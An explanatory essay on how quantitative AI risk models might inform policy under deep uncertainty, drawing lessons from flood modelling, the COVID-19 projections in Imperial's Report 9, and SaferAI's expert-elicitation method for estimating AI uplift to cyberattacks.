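# How quantitative AI risk models should inform policy under deep uncertainty: lessons from epidemic modelling

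## Risk, deep uncertainty and what regulators ask of a model

Quantitative AI risk modelling is the attempt to estimate numerically how likely an AI system is to contribute to a large-scale harm and how large that harm would be. The harms include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the loss of human control over AI systems. A risk model is an explicit chain of steps from a source of danger (such as a chatbot's skill at writing malicious code) to a harm (such as stolen money or hospital shutdowns), with probabilities and sizes attached to the steps. The field is young. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already commits the developers who sign it to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but it does not define them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts,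 reports that there is no consensus yet on what the state-of-the-art methods are.

Epidemic modelling is older than AI risk modelling and has faced much harsher public scrutiny. For decades, epidemiologists have given governments estimates during outbreaks, and governments have closed schools, bought vaccines and slaughtered livestock partly because of them. Some of the estimates were wrong, and people could find out which once the outbreaks ended. AI risk modelling has no such record, so it makes sense to look at what epidemiologists learned from theirs.

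### Models, parameters and risk

A model is a simplified description of some part of the world from which a person can calculate an answer. Merz and Thieken (2009), in *Flood risk curves and uncertainty bounds*, estimated flood losses in the German city of Cologne, and they use the word for a particular combination of assumptions, structure and parameters. One small piece of their calculation shows the difference between the last two. To turn water depth into damage, German flood planners had used this formula, among others:

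damage (as a share of the building's value) = 0.02 × depth in metres

The 0.02 is a parameter, a number the model needs as input. The straight line, in which every extra metre of water does the same additional harm, is the model's structure. Another formula in use took 0.27 times the square root of the depth, so that the first few centimetres do the most harm and each further one adds less. A metre of water destroys 2% of a building's value under the straight line and 27% under the curve. Estimating the 0.02 more carefully would not have shown a planner whether the line should be a curve. Merz and Thieken discarded the square-root formula and three other damage models because they produced implausible losses of around €100 million for floods that come every ten years or so, a check that was possible because Cologne floods often.

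Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, most simply by multiplying them. A 1% yearly chance of losing €100 million gives an average loss of €1 million a year, and so does a 0.01% chance of losing €10 billion. But a city that could absorb the smaller loss might be ruined by the larger one, so flood modellers usually report a curve showing the chance of exceeding each size of loss. A high score on a hacking test is not enough to make an AI system a risk, because harm also requires an attacker with a motive, a target worth attacking and a defence that fails. Jackson and colleagues therefore treat an AI system's capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves.

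### Chance, ignorance and deep uncertainty

Nobody can say how high the Rhine will rise next year, for two reasons. The first is that the weather differs from year to year, which is chance variation, or aleatory uncertainty. The second is lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty: hydrologists have a limited number of years of measurements, so they are unsure of the true odds of each water level. More data and better science can reduce the lack of knowledge but not the chance variation. Merz and Thieken show the two separately, plotting a curve for the chance of each level of damage and a band around it for their uncertainty about where the curve lies.

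The boundary between chance and ignorance depends on what the analyst knows. Fast water does more damage than still water, so an analyst with no data on flow speed will see houses flooded to the same depth suffer unequal damage and attribute the variation to chance. A colleague with a good hydraulic model could calculate much of that variation. The distinction is still useful to policymakers because they can only protect against chance, for example with a higher dike or a reserve fund, whereas when the problem is ignorance they can also fund research before deciding.

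The American economist Frank Knight drew a different line, based on whether a doubt can be measured. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) kept the word "risk" for cases in which someone knows how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to belong to such a group. His example of a measurable doubt is the champagne maker whose bottles sometimes burst. The share that bursts hardly changes, so the maker enters it in the accounts as a cost, like wages. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no such record of similar decisions to draw on. Regulators do not follow Knight's usage, and he would have classed much of what they call AI risk as uncertainty.

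Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study of policies whose effects reach decades ahead, define a broader condition. Uncertainty is deep, in their sense, when the experts cannot establish at least one of these things, or when the people who have to decide disagree about it:

- the right model of how the system works;
- the probabilities of the key variables and parameters in it;
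- how to value the possible outcomes.

They took the phrase from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who had used it about climate policy, but they wrote the definition themselves. It is broader than Knight's idea of uncertainty because it includes disagreement. If two experts are each entirely sure of conflicting estimates, a minister relying on them is still deeply uncertain. The definition also covers disagreements about values, which measurement cannot resolve.

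### A die, a river and a new kind of attack

A fair die involves almost no deep uncertainty. We know the chance of a six is one in six without throwing it. The players agree on the model, the odds and the stakes, so only the outcome of each throw is uncertain. If someone suspects that the die is loaded, they can use a long run of throws to work out how probable that is.

A river is a harder case, even with a century of records. At Lobith, where the Rhine enters the Netherlands, engineers have measured the flow since 1901. *Decreasing uncertainty in flood frequency analyses by including historic flood events* (Bomers, Schielen and Hulscher, 2019) fits a curve to the largest flow of each year up to 2018 to estimate the flood that has a 1-in-1,250 chance of occurring in any given year, for a long time the main Dutch design standard. The estimate was 14,215 cubic metres per second, with a 95%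 range from 10,594 to 20,685. The river had already carried 12,600 in 1926, so after 118 years of measurement the range still ran from below that flood to more than 60% above it.

Bomers and colleagues extended the record with flows that an earlier researcher had reconstructed back to 1772, then with twelve older floods known from historical documents. They filled the missing years by drawing at random from the smaller floods in the record. The range shrank to between 12,514 and 15,391, less than a third of its former width. The added data reduced the uncertainty that came from lack of knowledge, even though the estimates for the old floods were themselves very uncertain.

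But the narrower range holds only if the fitted curve has the right shape. Bomers and colleagues used a single family of curves, which they acknowledge leaves out uncertainty about the model. Upstream at Cologne, Merz and Thieken fitted seven families to two stretches of the record, giving fourteen models. A standard statistical test rejected one of them. The rest fitted the measured floods acceptably but diverged for the rarer floods that matter to dike builders. Annual floods at Cologne also showed a rising trend between 1846 and 2004, so although a long record gives better statistics, they may not describe the river as it is now.

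Leaving out old floods can make estimates of flood risk too low. On the Ahr, a small tributary of the Rhine, the official 1-in-100-year flood before the disaster of July 2021 was 241 cubic metres per second. CEDIM's *Hochwasser Mitteleuropa, Juli 2021* (2021), an early report by a German disaster research group, traces that figure to measurements that began in 1947. Those measurements do not include a flood of about 500 cubic metres per second in 1910 or one of roughly 1,100 in 1804. The group's first estimate put the 2021 flood close to that of 1910, or about twice the official figure.

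Even so, the uncertainty about the river is moderate. Hydrologists agree on the physics and can settle some of their arguments with data, and Dutch policy sets how much protection each dike must give.

Now suppose that a developer's tests show a new AI system finding and exploiting weaknesses in power-station software without human help, and that no attacker has yet used such an ability. All three of Lempert's conditions hold when we try to estimate the chance of a major blackout within a year of the system's release.

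Analysts can model the path from capability to blackout in several ways, such as a tree of successive events or a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables joined by conditional probabilities. Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on which form suits which AI risk. Most existing models also describe one likely line of attack against a fixed defence, although in practice defenders repair their systems and attackers try other routes.

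The probabilities are no more certain. Many have to come from expert judgement, and experts struggle when they have no earlier cases to calibrate on. An attack's overall chance of success also depends on whether its steps are correlated. If an attack has three steps, each with a 50% chance of success, it succeeds one time in eight when the steps are independent, but half the time when a single underlying skill decides all three. Most current models assume independence, although AI capabilities tend to rise together. A system that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at hiding it. Even with better numbers, people would still disagree on the last of the three conditions, because they differ on how to weigh a small chance of deaths in a blackout against the benefits of releasing the system now.

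Some evidence still exists. There are patchy statistics on ordinary cyberattacks, and experiments can measure how much an AI system helps a novice with a particular task. Knight thought the differences between his categories were a matter of degree, and that a case with no basis of comparison at all probably never arises. He worried about the form in which people state their guesses. An expert who puts the chance of a blackout at 5% gives the same kind of number as an insurer who has counted ten thousand house fires, and a reader cannot tell from the number how much evidence supports it.

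Knight conceded that the difference between known and estimated odds does not matter for a single decision taken in isolation, because a person acts on both in much the same way. Anyone who wants regulators to use expert probabilities can fairly cite him. But his concession fits a lone investor better than a regulator, who has to justify a decision to companies and citizens who reject the estimate. Lempert and colleagues warn that conventional analysis can end in gridlock when the participants do not share its assumptions. They add that a policy built around a best guess may fail badly if something unexpected happens. They and others have therefore worked on methods for choosing policies without agreed probabilities.

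### Three questions for a regulator

How good a model has to be depends on what the regulator wants to know. For Cologne, Merz and Thieken had two models of where floodwater would go. One included the city's dikes and flood walls but assumed a level water surface over a coarse map of the ground. The other simulated the flow over a detailed map that included buildings, but left out the flood defences. Merz and Thieken used the coarse model for river levels below 12 metres, where the walls mostly determine which areas stay dry, and the detailed one above 12 metres, where water flows over the walls. A council considering whether to raise the walls would learn little from the detailed model because it leaves them out.

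A regulator of AI may want to know whether a system has crossed a risk threshold, a level of estimated risk at which a rule requires action. For that, the model has to get the absolute level of risk right, at least near the threshold. Suppose the threshold is €1 billion of expected damage a year and a model of criminal hacking estimates €400 million, so the system appears to pass. But the model covers only the routes to harm that its builders thought of and could quantify. Participants in the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues suspected that many current methods produce something like a lower bound for this reason. Another €700 million from routes outside the model would put the system over the threshold. If a true lower bound is already above the threshold, however, the system has crossed it regardless of which routes the model leaves out.

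A model can help identify which measure would reduce harm most even if its estimate of total harm is badly wrong. If identity checks on users cut the modelled damage by 30% and faster software repairs cut it by 10%, identity checks still rank first when every damage figure is doubled. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can disagree widely about yearly damage and still rank the same interventions in the same order. But the model needs the right causal links, because omitting a route to harm can change the ranking. For example, criminals who steal a copy of the AI system and run it themselves avoid identity checks, so a model that omits theft could rank those checks too high.

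A regulator also needs to know how bad losses could get. An average is close to useless for this, since €400 million a year could mean a steady run of small frauds or long quiet periods broken by a catastrophe. The regulator needs estimates of rare, extreme losses, where evidence is thinnest and a model limited to well-documented attacks is least informative. A developer can therefore submit a model in good faith that is good enough for choosing between safeguards but not for declaring the system safe.

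### Why compare AI with epidemics

Floods illustrate the basic ideas, but a river does not react to a forecast, and people in an epidemic do. They stay at home when deaths rise and go out again when deaths fall, which changes the outcome the modeller was trying to estimate. Epidemics also grow so fast that infections doubling every three days increase about a thousandfold in a month. Governments therefore have to act while data are still limited, and waiting for better data is itself a choice that can do harm. AI regulators similarly have to make early decisions about risks that change quickly and that people react to. Jackson and colleagues already look to infectious disease epidemiology for one technique, running several models side by side and combining their results.

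AI risk models are harder to check than epidemic models. Epidemics recur, and after each one epidemiologists can compare the projections with the counts of cases and deaths, though those counts are imperfect. The AI catastrophes that risk models describe have not occurred, and records of near misses are poor, so modellers cannot validate a model against the outcomes it is meant to help prevent. They can still test some of its parts, for example by comparing an assumed boost to novice hackers with the result of a controlled trial. A human attacker could also adapt in a way that an evolving virus cannot, by reading the published model and choosing a route that the modellers left out.

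## How an epidemic projection is built and what it assumes

Most models of a respiratory virus sort a population into groups and calculate how many people move from one group to the next each day. The standard version has four groups:

- susceptible people, who can still catch the virus;
- exposed people, who have caught it but cannot yet pass it on;
- infectious people, who can pass it on;
- recovered people, who are immune, at least for a while.

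Epidemiologists call this the SEIR model, after the initials. Its core ideas date from the early twentieth century. All current models still contain them, according to *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023). Ferguson led the COVID-19 modelling team at Imperial College London and wrote the statement for the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic.

### From one day to the next

Suppose that one infectious person in a fully susceptible town would infect 0.48 others a day, and that people spend an average of three days in the exposed group and five in the infectious group. Three sums then take the model from one day to the next:

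new infections = 0.48 × infectious people × share of the town still susceptible

people becoming infectious = exposed people ÷ 3

recoveries = infectious people ÷ 5

At first nearly everyone is susceptible, so 100 infectious people infect about 48 others a day while 20 of the 100 recover, and the epidemic grows. When only half the town is still susceptible, 100 infectious people infect about 24 others a day. Once the susceptible share drops below about 42%, they infect fewer than 20 a day, recoveries outnumber new infections and the epidemic shrinks. The date of the peak follows from the falling number of people left to infect and is not chosen by the modeller.

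Multiplying 0.48 infections a day by five days gives a basic reproduction number, R0, of 2.4. R0 is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when everyone is susceptible. It depends on how often people meet, how easily the virus passes between them and how long they stay infectious, so it is not a property of the virus alone. The average falls as people become immune or see less of each other. Epidemiologists write its current value as R, and the epidemic grows while R is above 1. To bring R down to 1, a government has to prevent half of all transmission if R0 is 2, 58% if it is 2.4 and three-quarters if it is 4.

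### How many people catch the virus

A single equation gives the share of the population, z, that catches the virus by the end of an epidemic that nobody tries to stop:

z = 1 − exp(−R0 × z)

Each person who catches the virus makes R0 contacts that could infect someone. If a share z of the population catches it, the average person receives R0 × z such contacts. When contacts are random, the chance of receiving none is exp(−R0 × z). The people who receive none escape infection, and they make up 1 − z of the population.

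Because z appears on both sides of the equation, the easiest way to solve it is to guess a value for z, calculate the right-hand side, and use the result as the next guess. With R0 at 2.4, a guess of 50% gives 70%. Putting in 70% gives 81%, then 86%, then 87%, settling at about 88%. This is well above the 58% at which the epidemic starts to shrink, because many people are still infectious then and go on to infect others.

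To turn infections into deaths, the modeller multiplies by the population and by the infection fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die. For Great Britain, with about 65 million people and a fatality ratio of 0.9%, the sum is 65,000,000 × 0.879 × 0.009, or about 514,000 deaths. Changing the inputs one at a time moves the total by very different amounts:

| R0 | Fatality ratio | Share infected | Deaths |
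|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.9% | 88% | 514,000 |
| 2.0 | 0.9% | 80% | 466,000 |
| 2.6 | 0.9% | 90% | 529,000 |
| 1.2 | 0.9% | 31% | 184,000 |
| 2.4 | 0.4% | 88% | 228,000 |
| 2.4 | 1.4% | 88% | 800,000 |

Projected deaths are proportional to both the fatality ratio and the population. Entering the United States population of 330 million gives 2.6 million deaths, although this uses a fatality ratio calculated for Britain's older population. R0 has little effect on the total between 2.0 and 2.6, because most people catch the virus anyway, but a large effect close to 1.

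The equation overstates the share infected because people do not meet at random. Those with many contacts tend to catch the virus early, and once they are immune it spreads less easily through the rest of the population. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2025), a statisticians' critique of the British modelling, illustrates this with two simulated populations that have the same R0 and the same average number of contacts but differ in how those contacts are distributed among people.

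### Report 9

*Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), published on 16 March 2020, became famous for projecting 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. It compared two strategies for the period before a vaccine. Mitigation slows an epidemic but leaves R above 1, so immunity builds up as people fall ill. Suppression pushes R below 1 and has to hold it there. Ferguson's team had been modelling such policies for the government's scientific advisers for weeks, and wrote the report in a few days under public pressure to publish. Ferguson says the report was mainly meant to educate, by explaining how the strategies differ and showing that hospitals could not cope unless R fell below 1.

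The team used a simulation called CovidSim, which it had adapted from a model of pandemic influenza. CovidSim follows each person separately instead of counting people in four groups. It divides a map of the country into squares a kilometre wide, fills them with simulated people to match the census, and gives each person a household and, where it applies, a school or workplace. The virus spreads within those places and through chance contacts, which are more likely between people who live near each other. Roughly a third of transmission happens at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third elsewhere. CovidSim let the team represent household quarantine directly, without having to guess how far it would cut the average person's contacts, though a simpler model could have made the same basic point.

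The inputs were of mixed quality. Ferguson and colleagues took an R0 of 2.4 from the epidemic's early growth in Wuhan and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. They adjusted fatality data from China to the ages of the British population, which gave an overall fatality ratio of 0.9%, with a 95% range from 0.4% to 1.4%. The ratio rose from 0.002% for children under ten to 9.3% for people over 80. They relied on past influenza pandemics for school contacts, and on clinicians' judgement they assumed that half of critical care patients would die.

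They then compared five measures, alone and in combination:

- people with symptoms isolate at home for seven days (70% comply);
- everyone in their household stays at home for 14 days (50% comply);
- people over 70 reduce their contacts (75% comply);
- the whole population cuts contacts outside home, school and work by 75%;
- all schools and three-quarters of universities close.

With no measures, 81% of people in both countries caught the virus and demand for critical care beds peaked at more than 30 times the supply. The best mitigation policy combined the first three measures for about three months. It halved deaths, but around 250,000 people still died in Great Britain and more than a million in the United States, and demand for critical care beds was still about eight times the supply. A suppression policy that combined home isolation, household quarantine, distancing by everyone and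 closures reduced British deaths to between 8,700 and 39,000 over two years, depending on how many intensive care cases triggered the restrictions. Distancing was in force for about three-quarters of the time. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time", but noted that they had not considered its economic or ethical consequences.

The projection of 510,000 deaths assumed no control measures and no spontaneous change in behaviour. The report calls this scenario unlikely, and says earlier that people would very probably change their behaviour even without government orders. Ferguson defends including the figure, arguing that nobody can measure the benefit of a policy without a baseline. He adds that this baseline was too low in one respect, because it left out the extra deaths that would follow once hospitals ran out of beds.

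The headline figure is close to the final-size equation's 514,000 partly by luck. Multiplying the report's 81% by 65 million people and 0.9% gives only about 474,000. The simulation applied a separate fatality ratio to each age group, so its total need not equal the product of two rounded averages. Its death toll was also more sensitive to R0 than the equation's, rising from 410,000 at an R0 of 2.0 to 550,000 at 2.6.

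Several inputs turned out to be wrong. Ferguson later estimated that R0 in Britain was nearer to 2.8 or 3, and about 3% of infected people needed hospital treatment, compared with the 4.4% in the report. The epidemic was also further advanced than the team had thought. By 22 March, weekly intensive care admissions had passed 400, the highest trigger for suppression in any of the scenarios. The suppression scenarios therefore underestimated deaths in the first wave, although they overestimated demand for intensive care.

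The comparison between strategies was more robust. Ferguson argues that mitigation would have overwhelmed hospitals even with a fatality ratio of 0.3%, a third of the assumed value. If the need for beds also fell by two-thirds, demand would still be nearly three times capacity, instead of eight times. Report 9 is therefore better evidence for choosing between mitigation and suppression than for estimating deaths under suppression. But the argument holds only if people would not have reduced their contacts much on their own.

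### Testing the inputs

Each run of CovidSim took so much computing that the Imperial team tested few inputs besides R0 and the triggers. In 2021 a group of computational scientists published a much fuller test, using an updated version of the code. CovidSim has 940 parameters, though many, such as those for vaccines, had no role in Report 9. With advice from the Imperial team, the group tested 60 parameters and narrowed them down to the 19 that affected the results most. They then ran the simulation 3,000 times with different combinations of values for each of two suppression scenarios.

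Three parameters accounted for roughly half of the variation in deaths in one scenario and two-thirds in the other. They were the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before people with symptoms isolated. The first is a property of the virus, while the other two depend on what people do.

The simulation amplified the uncertainty in its inputs. The group measured uncertainty by dividing the standard deviation, a measure of spread, by the average. The result was about 20% for the inputs. For projected deaths it was 61% in the stricter scenario and 39% in the looser one, or about three times and twice the input figure. Report 9 had projected 8,700 deaths for the stricter scenario. The new runs averaged almost double that number, and a few reached five or six times that number.

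Magnification this large probably comes as much from suppression as from CovidSim. Suppression holds R near 1, where a small change in transmission decides whether an epidemic grows or dies out. The final-size equation is also more sensitive near 1. Raising R0 from 1.2 to 1.5 almost doubles the share infected, from 31% to 58%, while raising it from 2.0 to 2.6 adds only ten percentage points. The group did not test the 510,000 figure, so their result does not show that it was uncertain by a factor of three.

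Even with 19 parameters varying, the stricter scenario clearly underpredicted UK deaths. The group had kept R0 and the triggers fixed within each scenario, and in both scenarios the epidemic took off too late, which no combination of the 19 values could make up for.

### Rerunning the code

Imperial did not publish the code with the report. It released a version in April 2020, after Microsoft and the code-hosting company GitHub had helped to reorganise it. Software engineers were scathing. *Critiqued Coronavirus Simulation Gets Thumbs up from Code-Checking Efforts* (Chawla, 2020), a news article in *Nature*, quotes descriptions of the code as "horrible" and "a buggy mess". If the code was that bad, critics could reasonably ask whether its projections were meaningful.

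Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge, reran the simulation with the published code and reproduced the report's results. CODECHECK (2020), a scheme in which outsiders rerun the code behind scientific papers, issued a certificate on 29 May. The computational scientists who tested the 19 parameters also obtained the original, unpublished code. With it, they matched the report's numbers exactly on one cloud system but failed to match them on a Linux machine.

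For *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (2020), Rice, Wynne and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh ran CovidSim independently with the data available in March 2020. According to a summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness at the University of Washington, they found that no mitigation strategy could keep UK deaths below 200,000 without an effective vaccine. In the simulations, some restrictions on younger people reduced peak demand for intensive care but led to more deaths in later waves.

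A successful rerun shows that the code and inputs produce the published numbers. This rules out invented results and copying errors, but it cannot show that the inputs are right. If the team had typed 9% for the fatality ratio instead of 0.9%, every rerun would have projected about five million British deaths. The University of Cambridge made clear that Eglen did not review the epidemiology. A regulator who reran an AI developer's risk model would learn equally little about whether its assumptions were sound.

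Modellers also check whether the code correctly carries out the intended calculation (verification) and whether that calculation describes the real world well enough for its purpose (validation). For verification, Ferguson recommends comparing a complicated model with a simpler one. For example, CovidSim without its households, schools and workplaces should produce results much like those of an SEIR model. Imperial soon repeated its UK projections with a simpler model and final-size calculations, and got almost identical results. A team at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine also reached very similar results with its own model.

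That agreement is better evidence against a serious bug than Eglen's rerun, because a mistake in CovidSim's code would not have appeared in a separately written model. But it is weak evidence that the projections were realistic. If every team assumes that people will keep meeting as usual, all their models will be wrong in the same way when people stay at home.

### Mechanistic and statistical models

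CovidSim and the SEIR model are mechanistic models, which simulate how infection passes between people. A statistical model extends patterns in past data without simulating their causes. If hospital admissions have doubled every five days for three weeks, a statistician can project another doubling over the next five days. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle took a similar approach in its first American projections, fitting a curve to deaths.

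Statistical models stay close to current data, so they are useful for planning next week's hospital beds. They are a poor guide to what would happen if schools closed, unless the past data include comparable closures. With a mechanistic model, the modeller can estimate the effect of a closure by removing school contacts and running the simulation again. But mechanistic models need many more inputs, and *The need for methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling* (Streicher, Broadbent and Hellewell) warns that small errors in those inputs can produce large errors in the projection when an epidemic is growing exponentially. The paper recommends using both kinds of model. Its main evidence is the UK's projections for the Omicron variant in December 2021, which came from mechanistic models alone and proved far too high. When the two kinds disagree, modellers know that at least one is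 wrong and can look for the error.

Statistical models can also help work out what has already happened. Wood and colleagues wanted to know when UK infections had peaked in spring 2020. So few people could get a test that case counts were no help, so they worked backwards from deaths. Studies of patients had shown the distribution of times from infection to death, which has a median of about 23 days. The deaths on any one day therefore result from infections on many earlier days, in known proportions. They looked for the smooth curve of infections that best explained the daily deaths, and in that curve infections were already falling before the national lockdown began on 24 March.

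Mechanistic and semi-mechanistic models, which run simplified simulations of transmission, had shown infections surging until the lockdown. Wood and colleagues attribute this result to how the modellers let R change. In an Imperial analysis by Flaxman and colleagues, R could change only when a government introduced a measure, so any fall in transmission had to coincide with one. When Wood and colleagues let R vary smoothly in the same model with the same data, infections peaked before lockdown, so the original timing depended heavily on the model's structure.

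Their curve does not show whether the lockdown was necessary. The government had already asked people with symptoms to isolate and others to work from home, and many people were frightened. A curve of past infections cannot show how long people would have stayed cautious without a legal order, or how many more infections the order prevented. Estimating either requires a mechanistic model with plausible assumptions about how people behave.

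### Why behaviour is so hard to model

Most epidemic models treat behaviour as fixed unless a government intervenes. Ferguson admits that this is unrealistic and says that modellers lack a good quantitative understanding of how people respond to an epidemic. Biological quantities such as the incubation period are roughly the same in Milan and London, so modellers can estimate them for one city from early patients in the other, but willingness to stay at home varies between countries and over time. Even afterwards, its effect is hard to separate from that of government restrictions, because people tend to become frightened in the same weeks that governments impose them.

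Projected deaths depend heavily on how much people reduce their contacts. If people cut their contacts by 40% throughout an epidemic with an R0 of 2.4, the effective reproduction number falls to 1.44 and the final-size equation gives about 317,000 British deaths. If they cut them by half, it falls to 1.2 and the equation gives 184,000 deaths. A survey taken before the epidemic could hardly distinguish a 40% cut from a 50% cut.

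One of Ferguson's colleagues, Steven Riley, did try to include voluntary caution. In a paper that government advisers discussed the week before Report 9 appeared, Riley suggested that people would react to overwhelmed hospitals by keeping apart. This would partly suppress the epidemic and stretch it to up to 18 months, with between 400,000 and 1.7 million deaths. The toll was so high because Riley also assumed that the fatality ratio would rise four- or fivefold once hospitals were full. He concluded that the government should suppress the virus. Ferguson agreed that omitting behaviour left an important gap, but thought that history did not support such a long epidemic and that the extra assumptions would be hard to defend.

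Later evidence on voluntary caution was mixed. Bulgaria had lifted most of its restrictions by the autumn of 2020. In November and December, about 0.25% of its population died in a rapid wave, a larger share than the UK lost in the first two years of the pandemic. Ferguson takes this as evidence that voluntary caution does not reliably draw an epidemic out. Sweden's experience suggests the opposite. Wood and colleagues report that an Imperial projection for a policy like Sweden's implied about 35,000 deaths in the first wave, when about 6,000 occurred. Voluntary caution is one likely reason for the gap, though errors in other inputs could have contributed.

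A modeller in March 2020 could not have known whether Britons would behave more like Bulgarians or Swedes. Report 9 left out voluntary caution, which spared the team from defending a guess about its size but had the same effect on the calculation as assuming there would be none. Ferguson and colleagues themselves considered that very unlikely.

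## How an AI risk model turns test results into estimates of harm

To project deaths, an epidemic modeller multiplies the number of people infected by the share of them who die. A model of AI-assisted cybercrime can have much the same form:

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

If 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success causes $200,000 of damage, the total damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by a fifth, damage slightly more than doubles, because 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 is about 2.07. Modellers call such an increase in attackers' numbers, speed or success "uplift". Uplift is hard to estimate because AI developers measure how well their systems do on tests, not how many more crimes succeed.

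One of the first systematic attempts to get from one to the other comes from SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk management. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. choose the scenarios to model;
2. break each scenario into factors that somebody can estimate;
3. estimate the risk without AI;
4. pick risk indicators, which are measurable results, such as test scores, that bear on the factors;
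5. ask experts how each factor would change as the scores rise;
6. combine the answers into a range for annual harm.

Largely the same team then applied the steps to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025).

### Scenarios and a baseline

Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. The team classed attackers on a scale from hobbyists to the most capable state agencies, and took targets and methods from existing lists. This gave 560 possible scenarios. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past and dropped unrealistic ones, such as a hobbyist attacking critical infrastructure. The nine that remained ranged from phishing (sending emails that trick people) by an amateur to espionage by a state. Because the team also dropped scenarios in which they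 expected AI to make little difference, finding that AI raises the risk in most of the nine would be only weak evidence about cyberattacks in general.

Next, the team split each attack into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics that attackers use. An expert can judge a small step more easily than a whole attack, and a modeller can match it to a test of the relevant skill. But Murray and colleagues warn against splitting attacks too finely. Any list of ways to carry out a step will miss some, and if two experts picture different methods, their combined answers may not describe any real attack.

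The baseline data came from incident reports, police and government agencies, and security companies, mostly from the years before criminals used AI widely. The data are poor because attackers seldom reveal their failures and victims often don't report attacks, so nobody knows the true success rates. Cybersecurity experts reviewed the figures. To test one reviewer, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is a good sign, but the reviewer may still share mistaken beliefs that led the team to make unintentional errors.

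### From a test score to an attacker's chances

For risk indicators, the team looked at 24 cybersecurity benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. They rejected most of them, often because the tasks were multiple-choice questions or because another AI system did the scoring. They kept Cybench, which has 40 puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws from programmes that reward people for reporting them. The team ranked the tasks in each by difficulty.

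Neither benchmark tests skill at deceiving people. The team assumed that ability at hacking tasks gave some indication of ability at other tasks. Yet of the nine scenarios, amateur phishing, which depends on deception, had the largest estimated uplift from the AI systems of the time.

A trial comparing people with and without AI would provide more direct evidence than a benchmark. But trials are expensive, their results apply only to the AI system tested, and they cannot measure systems that do not exist yet. The team instead used expert elicitation, a structured way of getting probability estimates from specialists. They asked each expert to suppose that a certain benchmark task was the hardest an AI system could solve more than 90% of the time. The expert then estimated how likely a criminal group with full access to that system would be to succeed at a given step.

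The experts gave answers for five tasks of increasing difficulty. Connecting these answers gives a curve that relates benchmark performance to the chance of success. An analyst can use a new AI system's score to read the chance of success off the curve without consulting the experts again. This works until AI systems solve every task, which is where the curve ends.

The procedure was a variant of the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. In a standard Delphi study, experts first answer alone and give their reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, the experts revise their answers, and the cycle repeats until the answers settle. SaferAI's variant had two rounds, with a group discussion in between. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within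 that range.

This process takes a lot of work. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine took part, and they covered only one of the nine models, which dealt with ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. In these attacks, criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment. Each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates twice, one set for each of ten factors at each of five difficulty levels.

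The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert's estimate of a factor with AI was a third of its value without AI, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer at every difficulty level. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's, as they should if they were aware of their own uncertainty. The correlation averaged only 0.38, and for one expert it was 0.08.

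Report 9 relied on judgement for some of its inputs, whereas SaferAI's models rely on it for every estimate of what AI adds to an attack.

### Combining the answers

Since each answer comes with a range, the modellers turn it into a curve showing which values are more or less likely. For probabilities they use the Beta distribution, a family of curves that cover only values from 0% to 100%. For example, someone who has no initial view about a probability and then sees 3 successes in 10 attempts should arrive at a Beta curve that peaks at 30%, with a 90% range from about 14% to 56%. After 30 successes in 100 attempts, the curve still peaks at 30%, but the range is only about 23% to 38%. An expert who gives a narrow range is in effect claiming to know as much as someone who has watched many attempts.

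Quantities such as the number of attackers have no natural upper limit. For these the modellers use a related curve called PERT, whose average is:

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If the curve runs from 50 to 450 attackers and peaks at 100, the average is 150. The long upper tail pulls the average above the most likely value, so multiplying the experts' best guesses together would understate the expected damage.

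A computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation. It picks one expert at random, draws a value from each of that expert's curves, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results gives the uncertainty range. Because each calculation uses a single expert's answers, it combines a pessimist's high values with one another, and the range reflects disagreement between the experts.

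The modellers also have to specify which factors depend on which. They do this with a Bayesian network, in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first affects the odds of the second. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled. A skilled attacker succeeds at each step of an attack 90% of the time, and an unskilled one 10% of the time, so an attacker picked at random has a 50% chance at any given step. But nine in ten of the attackers who get past the first step are skilled, so that group's average chance at the second step is 82%.

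Over several steps, such connections change the result enormously. The table shows the chance that an attack with five steps succeeds:

| How the steps are related | Each step at 50% | Each step at 60% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3% | 8% | 2.5 times |
| All depend on the attacker's skill, as above | 30% | 37% | 1.25 times |
| All succeed or fail together | 50% | 60% | 1.2 times |

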